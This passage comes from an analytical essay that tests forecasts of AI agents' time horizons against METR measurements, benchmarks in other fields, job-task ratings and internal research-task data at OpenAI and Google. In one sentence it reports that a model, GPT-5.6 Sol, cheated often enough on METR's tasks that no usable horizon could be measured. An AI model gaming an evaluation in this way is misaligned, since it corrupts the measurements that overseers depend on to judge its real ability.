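| Model | 196.5 days (since 2019) | 130.8 days (since 2023) | 88.6 days (since 2024) | Measured |
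|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.3 hours | 7.2 hours | 8.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 hours | 9.9 hours | 13.9 hours | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 hours | 22 hours | 45 hours | about 40 hours |

All three lines are too low for the first two models, and the steepest comes closest every time. The result for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about the slope, because only 73 days separate it from Opus 4.5. In that time the three lines differ by less than half a doubling, which is well within the noise of either measurement. In an online poll taken shortly before METR published its result, the average guess for Opus 4.6 was 7.9 hours, close to the lines' projections.

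Astra, released 283 days after the starting model, makes it much easier to tell the two trend lines apart. The long-run line underestimates its time horizon by 1.6 doublings, and the line since 2023 underestimates it by 0.9. But Astra's horizon was measured on new tasks, so its place on the old scale is uncertain.

### Dated forecasts by people

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and explains how she arrived at them in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

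Fifteen days later, METR published its doubling time of 130.8 days since 2023. Extending that trend from a time horizon of five hours gives 42 hours at the end of 2026, just above Cotra's 80th percentile. Her adjustment for faster growth was therefore in the right direction but small. She had treated the recent trend as an upper possibility, but it turned out to be closer to the middle.

Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This February estimate did not exceed her median for December, but even slow growth would have taken the best horizon past it by the end of the year. If horizons doubled every seven months, the best would have reached 35 hours by the end of December. On 5 March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like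 those in METR's suite.

That revision may be somewhat high. Starting from Opus 4.6, time horizons would have to double every 108 days to reach 100 hours by 31 December. The trend METR reported in November is about that fast, but extending it from Astra's horizon of about 40 hours gives only about 85 hours by then. A new model slightly above the trend could still reach 100 hours, and the uncertainty in Astra's horizon is larger than this roughly 15-hour gap.

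In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel, which expected the best 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel's forecast was 0.13 doublings higher, or about 17 days of growth at 130.8 days per doubling, and almost eight months of the year remained. Estimates for later models are indirect. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons, and his ratios imply 80% horizons of roughly six hours for the model in use at Google and nine hours for the one at OpenAI. If the conversion holds, the panel's forecast was too low by about a doubling or more.

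People who expected much steeper growth were also wrong. In August 2025, when GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a commenter in the thread by tdo pointed out that the steepening curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. The commenter doubted that any model would close the gap in time. Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 3.2 doublings short of the curve. The best published value was still below four hours in May 2026. By the autumn, according to Naam, the original scenario had agents completing tasks that take people months.

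In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculated in April that if time horizons doubled every six or seven months, they would reach a 40-hour week in 2027 and a four-week month in 2028. He did not present these dates as his own prediction. In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of about a working week, earlier than the 2027 projection.

### The ceiling of the task suite

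The comparison became harder to interpret in 2026 because the best agents could do most of METR's tasks. Measuring a 12-hour horizon requires many tasks shorter and longer than 12 hours, so that the agent's failures show where its ability ends. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, but few of its tasks were close to that length.

TH1.1 had been an attempt to fix this. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR reported in January that only five of the 31 had measured human times. The other times were estimates. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated" and said that the method would need still longer tasks.

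Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because Opus 4.6 usually completed the many tasks of a few hours, which rules out a low horizon, but there were hardly any failures on long tasks to rule out a high one.

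A few tasks can change the estimated horizon a lot. As a simplified example, suppose that a suite has 20 tasks of 16 hours each, that an agent completes 13 of them, and that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. Its success rate of 65% at 16 hours puts the 50% horizon at 33 hours. The horizon would be 20 hours with two fewer successes and 57 hours with two more. In practice, the slope is also uncertain, which widens the range further.

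Joel Becker of METR described the same sensitivity, telling Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. His colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR later added a warning to its public chart that it considers values above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was already past that limit.

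A wide interval weakens some tests of a projection more than others. Opus 4.6's entire interval lies above the 2.9 hours projected by the seven-month line, so noise does not explain the gap. But the interval also contains the values of all three lines from January, so it cannot show which of them is most accurate. The next measurement, in June, did not help either, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to obtain a usable horizon.

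Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original study failed. At that rate, each successful timing would cost around $16,000, and METR needs several for a reliable average. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

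### METR's update of November 2026

METR released its longer suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put their main caveat in the report's title: the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the human times for the long tasks that TH2 adds are estimates, so the top of the new scale is less reliable than the part below a few hours, where METR mostly timed people.

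On the enlarged scale, the longest time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from the news site The Information. "About a working week" could mean anything from 30 to 50 hours, a range of 0.7 doublings. The models did less well on separate tasks that call for judgement, so the 3.6-month doubling time should not be assumed to apply to all kinds of work.

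A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which matches the fast trend line that a forecaster could have drawn in March 2025. The exact match is partly luck, given how few models determined the earlier slope and how much the tasks have changed. The 110-day figure is also closer to METR's previous results than it may appear. As of October, Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which includes 110.

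The new result counts against forecasts of an early slowdown. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to two technologies flattens from about July 2026, at a horizon far below a working week. Horizons also went on doubling in under four months, which counts against the forecast that the boost from reinforcement learning would start fading in 2026, although that forecast put the return to a seven-month pace in 2027.

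### What joining two suites does to a trend

A trend line that combines horizons from two task suites can bend simply because the suites differ. Suppose that the same agent's horizon is 1.5 times as long on the new tasks as on the old ones, and that only the most recent models are measured on the new tasks. The change of suite then adds 0.58 doublings that do not reflect progress. If the true doubling time is 131 days, the measured doubling time falls to 122 days on a three-year line and 108 days on a one-year line.

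GPT-5's horizon rose by a factor of about 1.5 with the move to TH1.1, so a difference of that size between TH1.1 and TH2 is realistic. If it went unnoticed, it could make the October trend look like the November one over a single year, even if growth hadn't sped up. It could equally hide an acceleration if the new tasks gave shorter horizons.

Researchers usually guard against this by running some agents on both suites and comparing the results. When METR did this for TH1.1, most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals. The comparison becomes harder as the difference in task length between the suites grows. GPT-4o would fail practically every task that takes a person a week, so its results would be almost no help in relating the longer tasks to the short ones. The newest models succeed at nearly everything on the old suite, so only agents of intermediate ability give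 informative results on both.

Results from such agents still cannot reveal an error in the human times for the longest tasks. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are 50% too high, every agent that completes those tasks is assigned too long a horizon, and the trend line becomes steeper at the top. If stronger people did the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, the horizons would be too short and the line would be less steep at the top.

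Nguyen and Fithian recommend that readers check diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A plot of agents' success against the time humans need for a task would show whether success keeps falling beyond 30 hours or levels off.

Cotra gives a reason to expect such levelling. A one-hour task, such as finding the cause of one failing test, is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is usually a collection of smaller jobs, which people can often finish sooner by sharing the work. If every long project could be divided cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the smaller jobs.

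She doubts that this will work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a long task by how many calendar days a large team would need. A project that many people can work on at once would then count as shorter than one that a single person must think through from start to finish. METR's existing rule against tasks that people could split up is easy to apply to an hour of debugging but much harder for a month-long project.

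The ECI gives a partial check that does not use the new tasks. Naam cites a rule of thumb, based on the models METR has measured, that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, which implies 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. Naam also reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most capable available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd's estimate agrees with TH2 on the horizon's length, while the ECI rule suggests a growth rate nearer to METR's October figure. Both methods assume that the relation between the index and the horizon holds beyond the measured range.

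Taken together, the later models fit a doubling time of three and a half to four and a half months clearly better than one of seven months. The comparison on unchanged tasks already supported a shorter doubling time in 2025, before the ceiling or the join between the suites could have affected the result. The published numbers don't establish that join firmly enough to choose a value within the range.

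### Evidence from one change of family

Every model in these tests is a reasoning model. The 110-day line starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on models built in the same general way, so this result mainly supports extending a recent trend within one kind of model. The tests don't show what happens when developers build models differently.

The only available test of that uses an earlier cut-off. Suppose a forecaster in late October 2024 ignored o1-preview and fitted a line to chat models alone, ending with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 29 minutes. The projection again depends on where the line begins.

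| Line through chat models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (doubling every 242 days) | 66 min | 91 min |
| From GPT-4o (doubling every 98 days) | 224 min | 484 min |
| Measured on the original tasks | 137 min | 289 min |

The slow trend line for chat models put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon 1.7 doublings too low, and the fast line put it 0.7 doublings too high. A doubling time of 120 days would have given the correct horizon. This is within the fast line's range of 72 to 151 days, which reflects possible error in GPT-4o's horizon. A forecaster who extrapolated the recent trend would have made a moderate error despite the shift from chat to reasoning models, without needing to predict that shift.

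This is some evidence for extrapolating across families, but it comes from a single transition, in which the new family began only slightly ahead of the old one on METR's tasks. If the initial jump had been larger, the line fitted to chat models would have given predictions that were too low. The line with a seven-month doubling time averages over the most changes in training recipe, and it has predicted less accurately than the lines fitted to recent models at both later cut-offs. For the next year or so, the trend among reasoning models is the better guide, as long as the leading models are still reasoning models.

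## Checking which kinds of work the trend covers

METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, which is the kind of work where developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example. Reasoning models may therefore have made time horizons grow faster in software and mathematics than in other work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which is weak evidence for this.

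Kwa and colleagues limited their forecast of a one-month horizon to software and research tasks, and METR has never claimed that its curve covers all work. They also listed ways their tasks are easier than real ones, and Witkin quotes this list in his criticism. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

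### Nine benchmarks from other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) was an early attempt to check whether the trend holds in other fields. METR ran almost no new tests, instead taking nine existing benchmarks with published scores and estimating how long their tasks take people. For benchmarks with scores for single tasks or groups of similar difficulty, it fitted its usual logistic curve, with an added term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For benchmarks with only an overall percentage, it assumed a slope b of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage.

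| Field | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | separate method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

METR's own tasks were in the middle of the first group, so the fast growth in time horizon on them was not peculiar to that set of tasks. The horizon grew at least exponentially in every field with a measurable trend. However, the doubling times are rough, especially those that depend on the assumed slope of 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the true slope is much steeper. When METR used the shortcut there anyway, the horizon appeared to grow faster than it really did.

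Computer use shows that a checkable result doesn't guarantee a long horizon. A program can verify whether an agent changed the right setting on a desktop, yet agents' time horizons on such tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind software, which is also METR's estimate. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of these computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

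Physical work can be even further behind. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on the original software tasks. A forecaster studying physical work can't take the current horizon from METR's chart, even if the growth rate turns out to be similar. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether those horizons usually catch up.

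The self-driving result is weak evidence about reasoning models, since Tesla's software is a different kind of system and METR measured it differently. But it shows that steady exponential growth can be slow. At 20 months per doubling, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with just over a year at four months per doubling.

Length hardly mattered for questions about videos, perhaps because a question about a long film may depend on only two short scenes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in those groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.14 per doubling of length. Extending that curve to a 50% success rate gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR generally excluded a benchmark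 when the drop per doubling was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

Price was no better as a substitute for human time on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, where o1's success rate had no significant relation to the price of the job. METR expected price to be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours and could not explain the result. The jobs resemble the software tasks on which human time does predict success, so a forecaster can't assume that a relation found on one benchmark holds throughout its field.

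This evidence supports forecasts for other well-specified intellectual tasks, provided the forecaster measures the present horizon in each task's field. It doesn't support predicting when models will be able to do whole occupations. Benchmark designers tend to choose problems that models may solve within a year or two, so the benchmarks favour fields about to progress quickly. METR also points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks leave out.

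### Job tasks graded by workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered a much wider range of work. They began with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job rated the responses from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. The researchers counted a rating of 7 or more, meaning usable without edits, as a success.

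Models succeeded 60% of the time. The fitted curve for all of them together is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log10(t)

where t is the human time in minutes. A task ten times as long therefore has a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. In roughly half of the job families, length made no statistically significant difference. The type of work mattered more, with success rates ranging from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the tasks that involve text.

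METR's formula uses doublings, so the slope converts to 0.27 × 0.301, or about 0.08. That is less than a seventh of the usual slope on METR's tasks and well below METR's cut-off of 0.25. The curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, even though no agent released by then had reached five hours on METR's tasks. The curve also pools weak models with strong ones. Human time fails the test that Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness, so 100 hours is not a useful measure of what these models could do.

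Even so, Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than METR's. The shallow slope explains most of this, because it means that a small improvement in success rate lengthens the time horizon a lot. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%. That is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, or about 0.35 a year. Dividing by the slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length gives more than four doublings of the time horizon a year.

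With METR's slope of 0.6, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 20 months. METR's trend since 2023, at 2.8 doublings a year, corresponds to a gain of about 1.7 in log-odds a year, nearly five times as much. By this measure, models improved much more slowly on ordinary job tasks than on METR's tasks, even though the doubling time was shorter on the job tasks. Grading errors may explain some of the difference. If raters reject some good work and accept some bad work, both the slope and the improvement will look smaller than they are.

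Comparing frontier models from 2023–2024 with those from 2025 gives an indirect test of whether reasoning training helped most with long tasks. Success rose by about the same amount at every task length, and the slope of success against task length hardly changed. Reasoning models came to dominate the frontier between the two periods, but the comparison groups models by date rather than by family, so other improvements could have hidden an effect of reasoning training.

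For this kind of work, a forecaster should extrapolate the success rate instead of the time horizon. Mertens and colleagues do this and project that by 2030 frontier models will produce minimally sufficient results on 88–97% of tasks, depending on length, and better-than-average results on 78–91%. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes the recent pace continues. The projection also covers only tasks that passed GPT-4's initial screening, and a worker's job usually includes other tasks.

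### Work that calls for judgement

AI research depends partly on deciding what is worth doing, and METR's November 2026 update included tasks that test this. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. METR employees considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

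The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model can apparently clear the bar without producing something METR would use. The ratings only rank the models, so a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from them or tell how many similar steps remain before models match a good researcher.

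What counts as human performance is also uncertain because it depends on who grades the work. METR's staff know what makes an evaluation useful to METR, but another organisation might want different designs. Experts can also disagree about which of two philosophical arguments is better. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Those who worked on pretraining credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later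 training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

These are recollections from a few people at one company, and it is hard to tell which side of a conversation an idea came from. Like METR's results, they show some recent progress from a low level. This evidence supports a forecast that judgement will lag behind coding in the near term, but it isn't enough to predict when the lag will end. That weakens forecasts that extrapolate recent gains in research judgement, such as one of the AI Futures Project's methods for forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher.

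### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The AI companies also have records of how agents perform on work delegated by their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, grouped such tasks by the estimated time a person would take. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes involved at least one human intervention.

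OpenAI published newer figures in November, in another post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These are its estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

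How easily a program can check the result doesn't fully explain these differences, since serving code can be run and tested yet has the lowest rate. Task length may also differ between groups, because glancing over a training run probably takes less time than rewriting a serving system. The rates can therefore help a manager decide what to delegate, but they don't measure how horizons differ between types of work.

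In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from the companies' data that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because he allows for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The METR horizons he calculates from the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

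His allowance for impossible requests can change the level a lot. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the requests as written. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, this makes its 80% horizon about a fifth as long. The growth rate stays the same as long as the share of impossible requests is constant.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check, using the geometric mean of each range's ends, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 hours for the second. A logistic curve through October's two rates crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 80% value matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because he adjusted his and this one extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. Both values are far below Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newest tasks.

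Naam's claim that the gap is also widening rests on OpenAI's data, since Google published figures for only one period. How fast OpenAI's horizon grew depends heavily on the reliability level and on how one fits the curve:

| Curve through OpenAI's rates | Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each month | 50% | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| Separate slope for each month | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
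| Slope of 0.6 in both months | 50% | 40 min | 153 min | 3.6 months |
| Slope of 0.6 in both months | 80% | 8 min | 31 min | 3.6 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely grows, because the success rate improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. With a common slope, both horizons double about as fast as on METR's newest tasks. METR found that a common slope predicted best on its own suite, but that doesn't prove it is right for OpenAI's requests. The calculation leaves out tasks shorter than two hours, though success rates on those tasks are better evidence about the 80% horizon. Naam's reading of OpenAI's chart favours slow growth.

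The forecast date depends heavily on whether the curves share a slope. If the target is for agents to complete eight-hour research tasks 80% of the time, then counting from October 2026, curves with separate slopes reach it in about seven and a half years and curves with a common slope reach it in 14 months. Both dates come from the same four percentages, so these percentages alone can't support a forecast at 80% reliability. They are better evidence about the 50% horizon, where the two methods give doubling times of 5 and 3.6 months.

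### Faster insiders and harder requests

One reply to Naam is that the companies and METR measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the work, so its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their usual work, as METR acknowledges. Naam accepts this and cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. METR's staff had about the same advantage on tasks from METR's own code.

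If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who knows its systems, a 16-minute task could take one of METR's testers up to 2 hours 40 minutes. OpenAI's 33-fold gap could then shrink to about threefold, and Google's to about fourfold. Both would be close to Redwood Research's estimate of a two- to threefold gap for internal company tasks. But OpenAI says only that a task's length is the time a human would take. If the estimates already assume someone without inside knowledge, the correction doesn't apply.

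At 3.6 months per doubling, a constant tenfold difference in speed would delay a forecast date by a year. That difference can't explain why growth inside OpenAI would be slower than on METR's tasks, unless insiders' advantage is changing over time.

Changes in what people delegate could explain slower growth. OpenAI finds that its researchers now hand over longer and higher-level tasks more often. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but tasks of the same length can also become harder. Suppose that agents' success rises from 50% to 70% on routine three-hour tasks and from 10% to 30% on novel ones. If the share of routine tasks falls from 90% to 50%, the company's recorded success rate rises only from 46% to 50%, even though the agents improved by 20 points on both types.

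Changes in which tasks people give to agents can also exaggerate progress. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that such changes among researchers may explain part of the rise since March. As people learn what agents are good at, they may stop assigning work that usually fails, and the success rate would then rise even if the agents had not changed.

A company could separate these effects by keeping a fixed sample of past requests and giving it to each new model, with the same tools and the same rules for judging success. If the company also timed experienced employees and newcomers on some of the tasks, it could convert the results to METR's scale. Existing records support short-term forecasts of how often a company's researchers will get usable work from agents, but forecasting how agents' ability on that work will grow requires results from the same requests over time.
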